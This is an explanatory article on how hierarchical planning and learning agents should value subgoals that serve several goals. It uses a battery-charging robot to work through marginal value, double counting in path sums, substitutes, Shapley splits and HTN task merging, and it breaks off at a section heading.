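# Valuing subgoals that serve several goals at once in hierarchical agents

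## Goals, subgoals and what it means to share them

In artificial intelligence, a hierarchical agent is a program or robot that pursues a large goal by pursuing smaller ones. To deliver a parcel across town, for example, a robot might choose a few intermediate conditions, such as having the parcel aboard and being at the right door, and work out separately how to reach each one, rather than search through every possible sequence of wheel movements. Two research traditions build agents like this. In hierarchical planning, a designer specifies how large tasks break into smaller ones, and a program searches for a combination that works. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the agent learns from rewards and often has to discover useful intermediate steps. How to find good steps remains unsettled. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues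 (2025) write that it is still not clear what makes a structure good.

A subgoal is an intermediate condition that an agent tries to bring about because it directly helps with another goal, called its parent goal. Top-level goals are those that the agent holds for their own sake or that somebody gave it, and subgoals get their value from them. Working out that value is fairly simple when every subgoal has one parent, but many have several. A subgoal with more than one parent is a shared subgoal. For example, a charged battery helps with almost anything a robot might do.

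### A robot with two errands

Suppose a robot with a nearly flat battery has two top-level goals today, to deliver a parcel to a customer and to photograph a building site. For the delivery, it needs a charged battery, the parcel aboard, and a route to the customer's door. For the photographs, it needs a charged battery, a working camera, and a route to the site.

One can draw this as a goal tree, a hierarchy in which every subgoal has exactly one parent. Each errand then has its own tree, and "battery charged" appears in both, with nothing connecting the two appearances. One can also draw it as a goal DAG (directed acyclic graph), where "battery charged" appears once, with one line to the delivery and another to the photographs. The graph is directed because each line runs from a subgoal to the goal it helps, and acyclic because no chain of lines leads from a goal back to itself. If a robot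 had to charge in order to reach the charger, its goals would form a cycle and it could achieve neither.

Software engineers draw such graphs to record what a system is for. Nguyen, Sebastiani and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Objective Reasoning with Constrained Goal Models*, define a goal graph as a DAG in which one element can contribute to any number of goals above it, so the definition allows shared subgoals.

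You can turn the DAG into a tree mechanically by making one copy of each shared subgoal for every route from it to the top. Turning the tree back into a DAG takes some knowledge of the world, because two nodes with the same label may stand for one event or for two. If the robot can visit both the customer and the site on a single charge, one charging node is correct. If they lie at opposite ends of the county, the robot has to charge before each trip, so the tree is more accurate because it has a separate charging node for each.

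The lines in either drawing can also mean different things. An AND-refinement satisfies the parent goal only if every subgoal is achieved, while an OR-refinement needs only one. *Language models are robotic planners* (2024) uses these standard names and borrows its goal models from requirements engineering. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate both refinements with a system for scheduling meetings. The system can schedule a meeting only by achieving five subgoals, one of which is collecting everybody's timetables. It can collect the timetables either person by person or from a shared calendar system.

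The robot's delivery is an AND goal because it requires a charged battery, the parcel and a route. The charged battery may itself be an OR goal, if the robot can either dock at the charger or fit a spare pack from the shelf. This affects the value of each subgoal. A full battery does nothing for the delivery while the parcel is still in the warehouse, so an agent that credits each of the three conditions with the delivery's full value counts that value three times. The charger is indispensable while it is the only source of power, but it matters very little to today's errands once a full spare pack is available.

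### Three things that "sharing" can mean

"Charging serves both errands" can describe a shared execution, a reused skill or a hub state. These are easy to confuse because charging a battery is a good example of all three.

In a shared execution, one event serves two goals. The robot charges this morning, and that one charge carries it through the delivery and the photographs. Xu, McAreavey and colleagues (2019), in *Intention Interleaving Via Classical Replanning*, give the case of a Mars rover that has to send home both its soil results and its images. It could connect to Earth, send the soil results, disconnect, connect again, send the images and disconnect again. Or it could connect once and send everything, which takes four actions in place of six. In their formal treatment each goal starts out with its own copy of "connect" and "disconnect". The planner may merge two copies only when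 both goals are ready for the same action at the same point, and only if the shortened plan still runs to the end without failing. (They keep the customary name "goal-plan tree" for their structures, and add in a footnote that these are really graphs.)

Reusing a skill is different from sharing a subgoal. Suppose the robot charges on Monday for the parcel and again on Thursday for the photographs, using the same docking routine both times. It has to learn the routine only once, but it charges twice, and each charge takes time and electricity. *ChatHTN* (2025) describes a planner that combines a language model with hand-written recipes, and gives a logistics example in which one plan uses the same truck-transport recipe twice. The taxi task, a standard test problem, also reuses a skill, since one driving routine serves both pick-up and drop-off.

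A hub state is a situation from which many possible goals are easy to reach. For example, a robot with no errands might sit fully charged in a depot in the middle of town, ready to complete whatever errand comes in next quickly. None of its actions has served a goal yet, and most of the errands it is well placed to do will never arrive. *Enabling-Condition Interactions and Finding Good Plans* (Nau, 1993) discusses a closely related case, in which achieving one condition also makes another easier to achieve. Nau thought that planning researchers had neglected this case in favour of the opposite one, where achieving one condition destroys another that the agent will need later.

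The three raise different problems of valuation. The value of a shared execution depends on what the robot would lose today without the charge. Valuing a reused skill also means keeping track of both the resources the routine uses on each call and the rewards still to come in the errand that called it. The value of a hub state depends on which errands are likely. So a result about one of these does not automatically apply to the others. For example, a proof that agents tend to head for hub states would not show that a planner overvalues a charge that serves two errands this morning.

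### The vocabulary of learning and planning

Reinforcement learning usually starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent acting step by step in an uncertain world. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999), the agent perceives the current state at each step and chooses an action. The environment then produces a numerical reward and a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. A robot's state, for example, might record where it is, how full its battery is, what it is carrying and which errands remain.

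The robot gets a large numerical reward when the customer has the parcel, another when the photographs arrive, and a small negative one for each minute on the road. It gets no reward for having a full battery.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in every state. One policy for the robot is "If the battery is less than a fifth charged, head for the dock; otherwise, go on with the nearest errand."

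The value function gives the total reward an agent can expect from each state onward if it follows a particular policy. Later rewards usually count for less, so the total has the form r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. At the same street corner, the robot's value is higher with a full battery than with an empty one, even though the robot gets no reward for charge itself. The action value is the total the agent can expect if it first takes a given action and then follows the policy. The robot can use action values to compare docking now with setting off at once.

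For the best possible policy these values satisfy a recursive equation, the Bellman equation:

V\*(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V\*(s′) ]

The value of a state is the immediate reward from the best action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states s′. Shared subgoals cause no special difficulty here. The value of being charged is calculated from what the robot does next, and in any one future it delivers the parcel once and photographs the site once, so each reward is counted once. Double counting becomes possible when the problem is too large to solve this way and the agent instead passes value down from goals to subgoals.

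Sutton and colleagues introduced the option, a reusable course of action with three parts: the states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a condition for stopping. In one of their examples, a robot docks with its battery charger. The option may start wherever the charger is in sight, and it stops when the robot docks or loses sight of the charger. A single action counts as an option that lasts one step, so the agent can compare "dock" with "roll forward one metre" on a common scale. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes options as the most widely used way of formalising extended actions.

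None of the three parts records why the agent started the option. Sutton and colleagues also allow a more liberal kind, whose behaviour can depend on what has happened since the option began, but not on anything earlier. The docking routine therefore runs the same way whether the parcel or the photographs prompted it. This makes the routine reusable, but it also means the agent has to record the purpose elsewhere.

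Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning works with tasks, such as "charge the battery", rather than conditions, such as "battery charged". *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026) explains that the planner repeatedly replaces large tasks with smaller ones, following predefined recipes called methods, until only directly executable actions remain. The robot's method for "deliver the parcel" might be to charge, load, drive and hand over. *Tutorial* (Bercher and Höller, 2018), an introduction to the field, stresses two differences from classical planning. The aim is to carry out the given tasks rather than reach a goal state, and the planner cannot insert extra steps wherever they would help. So the robot charges exactly where a method lists charging, and if the methods for both errands list it, the plan contains it twice.

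*But It Was True When I Checked* (Oates, 2026) uses a formal definition of hierarchical task network (HTN) planning in which decomposing a task means replacing it with a fresh copy of its subtasks, and every occurrence of a task has a unique chain of ancestors. Two occurrences can have the same name and still be separate pieces of work. An HTN plan is therefore a goal tree, or a set of them, by construction, even where doing a task once would serve several goals.

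A designer can try to avoid the second charge by writing another delivery method that skips charging and applies only if the battery is already full. Oates's paper concerns when such a condition has to hold. HDDL, the input language of the main HTN planning competition, requires it to hold only at some point before the method's first action, so unrelated actions may come in between. In Oates's example, a robot checks that the loading bay is open, maintenance closes the bay, and the robot then ships an order through the closed door. A condition shared by two goals can likewise stop holding before the second goal needs it. The robot could check that its battery is full, drain it on the way to the building site, and then set out on the delivery with no charge left, unless the driving action has its own battery requirement.

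### Ends, means and two questions

Philosophers distinguish terminal goals, which an agent wants regardless of their results, from instrumental goals, which it wants for their expected results. The same goal can be instrumental for one agent and terminal for another. The company that owns the robot wants deliveries for the money, but the robot has no further reason to make them, so delivery is a top-level goal for the robot. Charging is instrumental, so the robot should drop it when the reasons for it no longer hold. People mostly drop such goals without effort. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* observes that they usually don't drive to the supermarket for chocolate when they know it's gone, though they can get confused when they discuss means and ends in the abstract.

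The test is harder to apply when several goals share a subgoal. If the delivery is cancelled, the robot should still charge for the photographs. If both errands are cancelled, it may still have a reason to charge, because new errands usually come in by lunchtime. We can call value detached if it remains after the goals that justified it have gone or changed. Charging has acquired detached value only if the robot still treats a full battery as worth some trouble when no errand is present or likely.

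Adding up the instrumental values that a shared subgoal gets from each of its parent goals does not in general give a meaningful total, because the same final benefit can be counted more than once if several routes through the graph lead to it. Crediting the subgoal to one parent and ignoring the rest undervalues it.

A shared subgoal might gain so much weight that changes to the top-level goals no longer govern it. *Autonomous Generation of Sub-goals for Lifelong Learning in Robots* (2025) deals with a mild form of this problem. Its system passes activation from each goal down to its subgoals and weakens it on the way, so that a subgoal is always less active than the final goal and the robot skips steps it does not need. This damping keeps a subgoal below a single parent, but in an agent that added up contributions from many parents, a subgoal with enough of them would still outweigh any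 one. That need not be a fault. If a hundred errands depend on a charged battery, charging it should probably outweigh each single errand, provided that it loses this weight when somebody cancels the errands.

Derivations and theorems help establish what a shared subgoal should be worth, and experiments with planners and learning agents show how well practical shortcuts perform. Theorems and simulations also indicate when a subgoal's weight could stop depending on the top-level goals. Researchers test this more directly by changing or withdrawing a goal and observing what people, animals or artificial agents continue to do.

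## Derivation: what a shared subgoal is worth

A subgoal is worth the difference it makes to the best that the agent can do. To find that difference, one works out the agent's best plan twice, once with the subgoal available and once without it, and subtracts:

M(x) = V(with x) − V(without x)

M(x) is the marginal value of the subgoal x. V is the value of the best plan, which is the total worth of the top-level goals it achieves minus the total cost of its actions. "Available" means that the agent may pursue x but doesn't have to. M(x) is therefore never negative, since the agent can ignore x when it has no use for it.

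### Charging for two errands

Suppose the robot's delivery is worth 10, its photographs are worth 6, and the electricity for charging costs 3. One charge lasts all day, the robot has no other source of power, and everything else it needs is already in place. With charging available, it can do nothing (0), take only the photographs (6 − 3 = 3), make only the delivery (10 − 3 = 7), or do both (16 − 3 = 13). Without charging, it can do neither task and gets 0. Charging is therefore worth 13. Before subtracting the cost of electricity, it is worth 16, which we can call its gross value.

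An agent that keeps a separate goal tree for each errand undervalues charging. Charging is worth 7 in the delivery's tree and 3 in the photographs' tree, for a total of 10. This total is 3 too low because the agent subtracts the cost of charging once in each tree, though the robot charges only once. With n errands, each worth at least the cost c, the shortfall is (n − 1)c. In this example the mistake does no harm, since the robot charges either way.

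It does do harm when the errands are small. Suppose each is worth 2. Neither justifies recharging on its own (2 − 3 = −1), but the two together do (4 − 3 = 1). The agent that reasons tree by tree finds a loss both times and stays in its dock. In *How Do Reasons Accrue?* (2016), the philosopher Shyam Nair describes a person in the same position, who has to pay a $25 toll to cross town to see a film and eat at a restaurant. If the film is worth $20 and the restaurant $15, neither alone is worth the toll, but together they are worth $10 more than it.

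Keeping the trees separate and splitting the cost of the charge equally, 1.5 to each errand, can lead the robot to drop an errand it should do. The split works when both errands are worth 2. But if the delivery is worth 10 and the photographs only 1, the photographs appear to have a net value of -0.5, so the robot drops them, even though it is charging for the delivery anyway and could gain the extra 1 at no further cost. *A Constrained Capital Budgeting Problem with Applications to Repair Kit Selection* studies projects that share activities in this way and concludes that one cannot assign an activity's fixed cost to a single project.

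Comparing every combination of errands gives the right answer, but the number of combinations doubles with each new errand. TU Delft's lecture slides *Project Selection* describe the general problem. Each project brings in or costs money, some projects are prerequisites for others, and the task is to find the most profitable set that includes all its own prerequisites. The errands are projects that bring in money, and charging is a prerequisite that costs money. *A Selection Problem of Shared Fixed Costs and Network Flows* (Rhys, 1970) reduced problems of this type to a flow through a network, which is faster to solve than comparing every combination.

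The problem reduces to finding a minimum cut in a network of pipes. A pipe runs from a source to each errand, as wide as the errand is worth, and another runs from each preparation to a drain, as wide as the preparation's cost. Pipes of unlimited width join each errand to its preparations. Separating the source from the drain means cutting, for each errand, either its own pipe, which represents giving it up, or the drain pipes of all its preparations, which represents doing them. The minimum cut is therefore the smallest possible total of worth given up and costs incurred, and subtracting it from the errands' total worth gives the best net value. For errands worth 10 and 6, and for two errands worth 2 each, the minimum cut is the charging pipe, which has width 3, so the net values are 16 − 3 = 13 and 4 − 3 = 1. To find the marginal value of charging, one makes its drain pipe unlimited in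 width so that charging is never chosen, solves the problem again, and compares the net values.

The largest flow through the pipes also gives a way to split the costs so that no errand in the best plan has a share larger than its value. But finding this split requires solving the whole problem first, so it can't replace the calculation. The 2004 review *Selection, Provisioning, Shared Fixed Costs, Maximum Closure* traces these efficient methods to work on freight handling and open-pit mining.

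They depend on every preparation being compulsory. If a goal can be met in several ways, the problem includes set cover (choosing the smallest collection of items that together meet every need), and no known method solves every case in polynomial time. A limit on a resource, such as the hours the robot can spend in its dock, also takes the problem outside the simple network form. The repair-kit paper handles such a limit by Lagrangian relaxation, which replaces the limit with a penalty for each unit of the resource used.

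### Counting along paths

A planner can also make the opposite mistake and count one benefit twice. Suppose the robot has a single job, to photograph the site, and the job is worth 10. The robot needs to be at the site (A) and to have its camera running (B), and both need a charged battery (X). In a goal DAG, the job, A, B and X form a diamond.

A path sum passes the full value of each goal down to each of its subgoals, then adds up the values each subgoal receives. The job passes 10 to A and 10 to B, and each passes its 10 to X, so X gets 20. But a robot that can't charge loses one job worth 10, so the gross value of X is 10. The values of 10 for A and B are correct, because losing either one loses the whole job, but adding them at X counts the same 10 twice.

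Now suppose X needs two further things, both of which need some deeper subgoal, and so on down. Each diamond doubles the number of paths, so at the bottom of a chain of k diamonds the path sum is 2ᵏ times the value of the job. Ten diamonds take only 31 nodes, and the subgoal at the bottom gets 10,240 for a job worth 10. In general,

P(x) = Σ v(g) · n(g, x),

where v(g) is the worth of top-level goal g and n(g, x) is the number of paths from g down to x. A program never has to list those paths. It does one addition per line in the graph, so the running time stays small while the total explodes.

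Path sums are sometimes right, which makes the error hard to spot. For the robot with two errands, the path sum for charging is 10 + 6 = 16, which equals the gross value because the two lines lead to different benefits. Taking the largest incoming value instead of the sum corrects the diamond but gives 10 instead of 16 for the two errands. The same choice between sums and maxima arises in planning heuristics that estimate costs. Passing down the names of the top-level goals and adding their worth only at the end works in both cases. We then count the job once at X, even though its name arrives twice, and count both the delivery and the set of photographs at charging.

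People who write lists of objectives can make this mistake too. Keeney's column on oil and gas decisions, *Value-Focused Thinking* (2012), separates fundamental objectives (terminal goals) from means objectives (instrumental goals). Fewer pipeline accidents would mean fewer deaths, less environmental damage and more operating time, which in turn brings lower repair costs and more revenue. Keeney's rule is to score alternatives only on the fundamental objectives. Awarding points for avoiding accidents as well would count the same lives twice.

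*Graph Theory for Consent Management* (2024) deliberately uses an additive rule. It models personal data flowing through a series of algorithms and sets each output's value to the sum of its inputs' values. If every original input starts at 1, the final value shows how often the algorithms have used the inputs, which the paper treats as a hint of their importance. It also notes that a sub-additive rule, where the whole is worth less than the sum of its parts, may suit some settings better. A count of uses is a useful statistic, but it doesn't measure how much would be lost if the data disappeared.

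### An upper bound

Marginal value can't grow without limit in this way. If no top-level goal has negative value, no action has negative cost, and doing nothing has zero cost, then no subgoal's marginal value exceeds the total value of the top-level goals.

Let W be that total. A plan can collect each goal's value at most once, and costs can only reduce the result, so V(with x) ≤ W. Without x the agent can still do nothing, so V(without x) ≥ 0. Subtracting gives M(x) ≤ W.

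In a goal DAG with additive costs, we can replace W with a smaller quantity, the worth of only the top-level goals above x. Removing x and everything that depends on it from the best plan containing x leaves a workable plan, because what remains keeps all its prerequisites. This reduced plan costs no more than the original and loses at most the worth of the goals above x. The best plan without x is at least as good as the reduced plan, so a charge that helps only with the delivery is worth no more than 10, whatever other errands the robot has.

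The condition about doing nothing is easy to violate. If the company pays a fine of 20 whenever a parcel is late, a robot that stays in its dock scores −20, and charging its battery for a delivery worth 10 is worth up to 30. The bound holds again if we measure every value relative to doing nothing, which makes the delivery worth 30.

Under the bound, a shared subgoal can still be worth more than most of its parent goals combined. If a charge serves a hundred errands worth 10 each, it may be worth close to 1,000. An agent that values the charge at 1,001 has either miscounted or values charging for something other than the errands.

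### Substitutes

The bound assumes the worst case, in which losing the subgoal means losing every goal above it. Usually the agent has an alternative. Suppose the robot has a spare battery pack that lasts all day, and fitting it subtracts 4 from the robot's payoff. With charging available, the robot still gets 16 − 3 = 13. Without it, the robot fits the pack and gets 16 − 4 = 12. The marginal value of charging therefore drops from 13 to 1, and its gross value from 16 to 4.

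More errands don't change this. With a hundred errands worth 10 each, the robot gets 997 by charging and 996 with the pack, so the difference is still 1. Fitting the pack allows any plan that a free charge would allow and lowers the total by 4, so the gross value of charging cannot exceed 4. It can be lower if the errands are worth little. If they are worth 3 in total, fitting the pack isn't worthwhile, and the gross value of a charge is 3. A path sum cannot include the pack and would give the charge a value of 1,000.

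The cap depends on how many errands one substitute can serve. If one pack lasts for only one errand, the robot without a charger must fit two packs for the delivery and the photographs, and it ends the day with 16 − 8 = 8. The gross value of charging is then 8, and it grows with the number of errands.

Computer scientists use the same measure to price links in a network. In *Vickrey Prices and Shortest Paths* (2001), Hershberger and Suri define a link's value to somebody sending data between two points as the length of the shortest route without the link minus the length of the shortest route with it. In the payment rule they study, the network pays the owner of a link on the shortest route an amount equal to the length of the shortest route without the link, minus the length of the shortest route if the link were free. This payment is the link's gross value in the sense used here. Computing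 these values one at a time means solving the problem again for every link on the route. For networks whose links run both ways, Hershberger and Suri show how to compute them all in about the time it takes to find shortest routes from one starting point, so marginal values can be quick to compute when the problem's structure helps.

Economists had reached the cap a century earlier. The Austrian economist Friedrich von Wieser reports in *Natural Value* (1889) that his colleague Böhm-Bawerk limited the value of any replaceable good to its "substitution value". If a few cartloads of bricks for a house are destroyed, the builder sends for more, so the loss is whatever the replacement bricks would otherwise have been used for, not the house. Wieser was uneasy about measuring value by loss, because two owners with identical goods and the same best plan would value the goods differently if one had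 a better fallback plan. The owner with the worse fallback would value them more. This is the right result for a robot deciding how much effort to spend on its charger, since a robot with no spare battery pack has more to lose, though it may look odd to someone who wants to divide up the proceeds.

### Complements and the Shapley split

Wieser also objected that values measured by loss don't add up to the value of the whole. In his example, three goods produce 10 when used together, and each would produce 3 if used separately in other combinations. If the owner loses any one of them, the other two produce 6 instead of 10, so the loss is 4. The three goods are then valued at 12 in total, though they can produce only 10. The gap is larger for a hunter who faces a tiger and has a rifle and one cartridge left. If a successful shot is worth 100, losing either the rifle or the cartridge loses the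 full 100, so the two are valued at 200 in total for a single shot worth 100.

With substitutes, the error is in the opposite direction. If the robot's dock and its spare pack are both free to use, losing only one of them doesn't change the total value, but losing both lowers it by 16.

Each marginal value is still correct as a measure of what is lost when that one item is removed and the others stay. The value of a bundle is what is lost when the whole bundle is removed, so the rifle and cartridge together are worth 100, because the hunter loses 100 without them. The error comes only from adding the separate marginal values, which a path sum does at every node where lines meet.

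Wieser wanted figures that do add up, and proposed to find them by comparing many combinations. For example, if x + y = 100, 2x + 3z = 290 and 4y + 5z = 590, then x = 40, y = 60 and z = 70. He recognised that the lone hunter has only one equation for two unknowns.

The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, divides the total in such cases by considering every order in which the items could be added one at a time. Each item's share is the average amount it adds to the total across those orders. The rifle adds nothing if it comes before the cartridge and 100 if it comes after, so each gets 50. The dock and the free spare pack get 8 each. In the diamond, if we treat A, B and X as three separate requirements, each gets 3⅓. The shares always add up to the total, so no value is counted twice.

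But a subgoal's share of the credit is a poor guide to what to do. Suppose achieving X reduces the agent's reward by 5, while A and B don't reduce it at all. Achieving X secures a job worth 10, for a net gain of 5, but an agent that will give up no more than X's share of 3⅓ turns the job down. The same agent would give up as much as 8 to protect a dock it doesn't need, since the spare pack would do. Shares also depend on how finely the work is described. If charging is split into "plug in" and "wait", there are four requirements with shares of 2.5 each, so charging's total share rises from 3⅓ to 5, even though its marginal value is still 10.

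*Möbius transforms and Shapley values for vector-valued functions* (Forré and Jansma, 2025) extends the rule to directed acyclic graphs. It divides each benefit among the basic items at the bottom of the graph in proportion to the number of paths from each item to the benefit. Dividing by the total number of paths prevents the explosion. In the diamond, X is the only basic item and both paths start from it, so it receives 2/2 of the 10. In a chain of ten diamonds, it still receives the whole benefit, as 1024/1024.

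The number of paths still affects how credit is divided, though. If the job also needs a permit, joined to it by one direct line, two paths lead from X and one from the permit. X then gets 6⅔ and the permit 3⅓, although the job fails if either is missing. With ten diamonds in a row between X and the job, X gets 1024/1025 of the credit. Forré and Jansma derive their formula from three axioms. Under one of them, intermediate nodes that contribute nothing of their own can be removed without changing any other node's share, provided the number of paths stays the same. This is reasonable when the paths represent something real, but in a goal graph they may only reflect how a designer chose to write the task down.

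### Adding up reasons

Philosophers have a parallel debate about whether several reasons for one act add up to a stronger reason. Nair starts with the rule that two reasons of strengths m and n together support an act with strength m + n. This works for the toll bridge, where 20 + 15 is more than 25. It fails when he changes the story so that the film's only showing and the restaurant's only sitting are at the same hour. The two reasons to cross the bridge are then no stronger together than the stronger one alone, and the toll is no longer worth paying.

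Nair's explanation is that both reasons are derivative, meaning that they are reasons to cross only because crossing is a means to something else. He proposes that only non-derivative reasons add, but he recognizes that the reasons for crossing in the original story were also derivative, yet they did add. His provisional fix is to add the reasons for the ends themselves whenever one can pursue both ends, and to discount them when pursuing one end makes the other harder.

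Marginal value is consistent with this in every version of the story because it is calculated by comparing whole evenings, not by adding values at the bridge. If the film and the meal are compatible, the best evening across the bridge is worth 35 − 25 = 10. If they clash, it is worth 20 − 25 = −5, so staying at home is better. If dinner makes you late for the film, the evening is worth whatever a meal and half a film are worth.

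This solution requires a common scale for evenings. Nair considers deriving every reason from a single one, such as pleasure, which would determine how all reasons add up. He doesn't rely on this, partly because he wants to allow for several things to matter in their own right. His later paper, *"Adding Up" Reasons* (Nair 2021), uses probability. One can measure the strength of a reason to believe something by how much more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false, on a logarithmic scale. Strengths then add when the pieces of evidence are independent both given that the belief is true and given that it is false. The essay *Nair on adding up reasons* finds no equally good account for reasons to act, and suggests starting from how much a fact raises the expected utility of the act, which would make the philosophers' question similar to the planner's.

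In some current agents, a designer sets the weights that put different values on a common scale. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a household agent with seven values, including stewardship and the security of its surroundings. A language model scores how much each step advances each value, and the agent's overall score is the weighted sum over all its steps. Tidying the room advances both stewardship and security, so both weighted scores count toward the total. This counts one benefit twice if the designer thinks the two values are names for the same benefit of a tidy room, but not if the designer thinks the benefits are separate. The sum is calculated the same way in either case, and the strong correlation that Zhang and colleagues found between the two scores is compatible with both.

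After each success, their agent also looks for subgoals to merge. It scored 17.1 on average with this step and 18.3 without it, a small difference compared with the spread of more than 7 in each condition. The scoring formula has no term for time or effort, so saving a trip by merging subgoals doesn't directly raise the score. To value shared executions properly, an agent has to count the time and effort they take as well as their benefits.

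### Withdrawing the parents

Suppose the robot has three errands worth 5 each, all of which need the same charge, and charging subtracts 3 from the total value. We then cancel the errands one by one.

| Errands left | Gross value of charging | Value after the cost of 3 | Should the robot charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 12 | Yes |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | Yes |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

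Cancelling one or two errands lowers the value of charging, but the robot still charges until the owner cancels the last one. The combined worth of the errands can fall from 15 to 3 before the best plan changes. Until then, the robot should keep heading for its dock even if the owner cancels a delivery. This behaviour doesn't show that charging has become a goal in its own right, though an observer might think so.

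No single errand now decides whether the robot charges, so a customer can't stop it charging by cancelling one parcel. The top-level goals still control charging jointly. The owner can stop the charging by cancelling all three errands, or by keeping them and adding a goal that charging would frustrate, such as saving power during a shortage, provided that goal is worth more than 12. The goals lose control only if charging has acquired detached value, which can be hard to detect when the robot may also be charging for errands it expects. If a new errand worth 5 has probability p of arriving before the next chance to charge, charging for it now makes sense when 5p > 3, or p > 0.6. A fair test for detached value has to rule out this reason for charging, for instance by telling the robot that it will get no more work.

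Varying the cost of a charge reveals more than cancelling errands at a fixed cost. As the owner cancels the errands one by one, the most that a correctly reasoning robot will pay for a charge falls from 15 to 10, then 5, then 0. If the robot uses a path sum and each errand reaches charging through one diamond, its limits are 30, 20, 10 and 0. With one errand left and a charge costing 8, this robot overpays, losing 3 on the day. But it stops charging when the owner cancels all the errands, because every term in a path sum is a multiple of some top-level goal's value and the sum is then zero. Overcounting alone therefore does not give a subgoal value independent of the goals above it. If charging has acquired a detached value of 4, the robot's limits are 19, 14, 9 and 4. At a cost of 3, all of these robots behave alike until the owner cancels the last errand, after which only the one with the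 detached value keeps charging.

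## Formal results: sharing a subtask in HTN planning

In the calculations above, the robot could skip charging when it wasn't worthwhile. In HTN planning, once the planner has chosen a method that lists charging, the robot must charge, even if its battery is already full. So we have to check whether the rules let the robot charge once for two errands before we ask what a shared charge is worth.

### From tasks to actions

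A task network is a collection of tasks with constraints on their order. Primitive tasks are actions. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. Compound tasks are larger tasks that methods break down, and each method contains a smaller task network.

Geier and Bercher (2011), in *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion*, give a simplified version of the rules. When a method's subtasks replace a compound task, they keep their order from the method and inherit the compound task's ordering relative to other tasks. If the robot must deliver the parcel before it locks the depot, every step of the delivery must come before the locking.

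Once only actions remain, the planner has a solution if it can arrange them in a sequence that respects all the ordering constraints and meets each action's preconditions when its turn comes.

*Hierarchical Planning* (Alford, Shivashankar and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of shared work with two tasks, t1 and t2, that have no order between them. The method for t1 is "setup" then action a1, and the method for t2 is "setup" then action a2. The standard rules permit four action sequences, such as (setup, a1, setup, a2), and all four contain two setups. The Action Notation Markup Language (ANML), a planning language for problems that involve time and resources, also lets the tasks share one setup, which adds two shorter plans, (setup, a1, a2) and (setup, a2, a1).

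### Merging two tasks

To compare these rules, Alford and colleagues define Goal-Task Networks, which can contain both tasks and goals. The planner tracks the current state of the world and the remaining network. It may work on an item only if nothing left in the network has to come before it. We call such an item ready.

The planner can execute a ready action, or replace a ready compound task with one of its methods. It can also place subgoals in front of a ready goal, which stays in the network, or remove a ready goal that is already true. It has solved the problem when the network is empty, and the plan is the list of actions it executed.

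Sharing adds one more step, merging. Two tasks may merge if they have the same name and are both ready. The planner deletes one, and the other must then come before everything that either had to precede. In the example, the planner replaces t1 and t2 with their methods, finds both setups ready, and merges them. Both a1 and a2 must now come after the remaining setup. Merging is optional, so every plan that was a solution without merging is still one.

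Because two tasks can merge only when both are ready, ordering constraints can prevent sharing. If the owner wants the delivery finished before the robot starts on the photographs, the second charge has to wait until the delivery is done. The two charges are then never ready together and can't merge, even if one charge would power the robot all day. The order of steps within the methods can also limit sharing. If the delivery's method is to charge and then load a map, and the photographs' method is to load the map and then charge, the robot can share either the charging step or the map-loading step, but not both.

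The condition is loose in another respect, because the planner merges tasks by name. If two deliveries both list a task called "load parcel", the planner may merge the two tasks and load one parcel for two customers. The plan fails only if a later action has a precondition that the missing parcel leaves unmet. A designer who allows sharing therefore has to give different names to tasks that must happen separately.

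Alford and colleagues prove that the planner only needs to merge actions, because instead of merging two compound tasks, it can replace both using the same method and then merge the resulting parts. This lets them translate sharing into ordinary HTN planning. They add a fact to the state that records which action the robot executed last, and they give every occurrence of an action two methods. One method executes the action, and the other has no steps and can be used only if the robot has just executed that same action. The robot thus performs the setup once, and the planner marks the other copy as done before the robot does anything else.

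The translation as printed is slightly too permissive. If one method lists setup twice in a row, the two can't merge, because the second has to come after the first. But in the translated problem, the planner can mark the second as done without repeating it, since setup was the last action. Putting a do-nothing action between them prevents this.

### Inserting actions and releasing goals

Task insertion lets the planner add any action whose preconditions hold, whether or not a method includes it. Suppose the battery is flat and neither errand's method includes charging. Under the standard rules, which forbid extra steps, the robot has no plan. With insertion, the planner can add a charge at the start that serves both errands. But insertion only adds actions, so if both methods include charging, the robot still has to charge twice.

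The designer can therefore get a shared charge without any merging by leaving charging out of the methods. The planner then adds a charge when an action requires one, as in classical planning, but the methods no longer guide the planner towards charging.

Alford and colleagues show that a planner allowed both relaxations, inserting actions and merging tasks, can merge two tasks whenever possible without losing any plan. Merging deletes one of the tasks, but the planner can insert that task's actions again if a plan needs them. Without insertion, merging early can rule out a solution, for example when the robot needs to charge twice.

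Hierarchical goal networks avoid most duplicate work in another way. *A Hierarchical Goal-Based Formalism and Algorithm for Single-Agent Planning* (Shivashankar, Kuter and colleagues, 2012) replaces tasks with conditions. Its method for sending a package between cities has three subgoals: the package is at the first airport, then at the second airport, then at its destination. If the package starts at the first airport, the planner removes that subgoal without taking any action, which is called releasing the goal.

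For the robot, both errands would have "battery charged" as a subgoal. The robot charges for the delivery, and when it turns to the photographs, the planner releases the second occurrence of the subgoal if the battery is still charged. The two subgoals don't have to be ready at the same time, so this works even when the owner fixes the order of the errands. The planner checks the battery's current charge, so the robot charges again if the battery has run down in the meantime.

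Shivashankar and colleagues point out that completing a task is not the same as making a condition true. A common mistake is to translate the goal "A and B" into a task for achieving A followed by a task for achieving B, even though achieving B may undo A. The 2000 International Planning Competition disqualified SHOP, an HTN planner, after an incorrect translation led it to return a wrong answer. Releasing a goal carries a related risk, because nothing keeps its condition true afterwards.

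An HTN can imitate release if the task "get the battery charged" has an extra method that has no steps and applies only when the battery is charged. Alford and colleagues use this device to translate goals into tasks. Its effect depends on when the planner checks the condition, which is the problem Oates studied. Under the stricter reading, the condition must hold immediately before the method's first action. Oates translates this reading into ordinary HTN planning by adding two facts that act as a lock, preventing unrelated actions between the check and that first action.

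### How hard it is to find a plan

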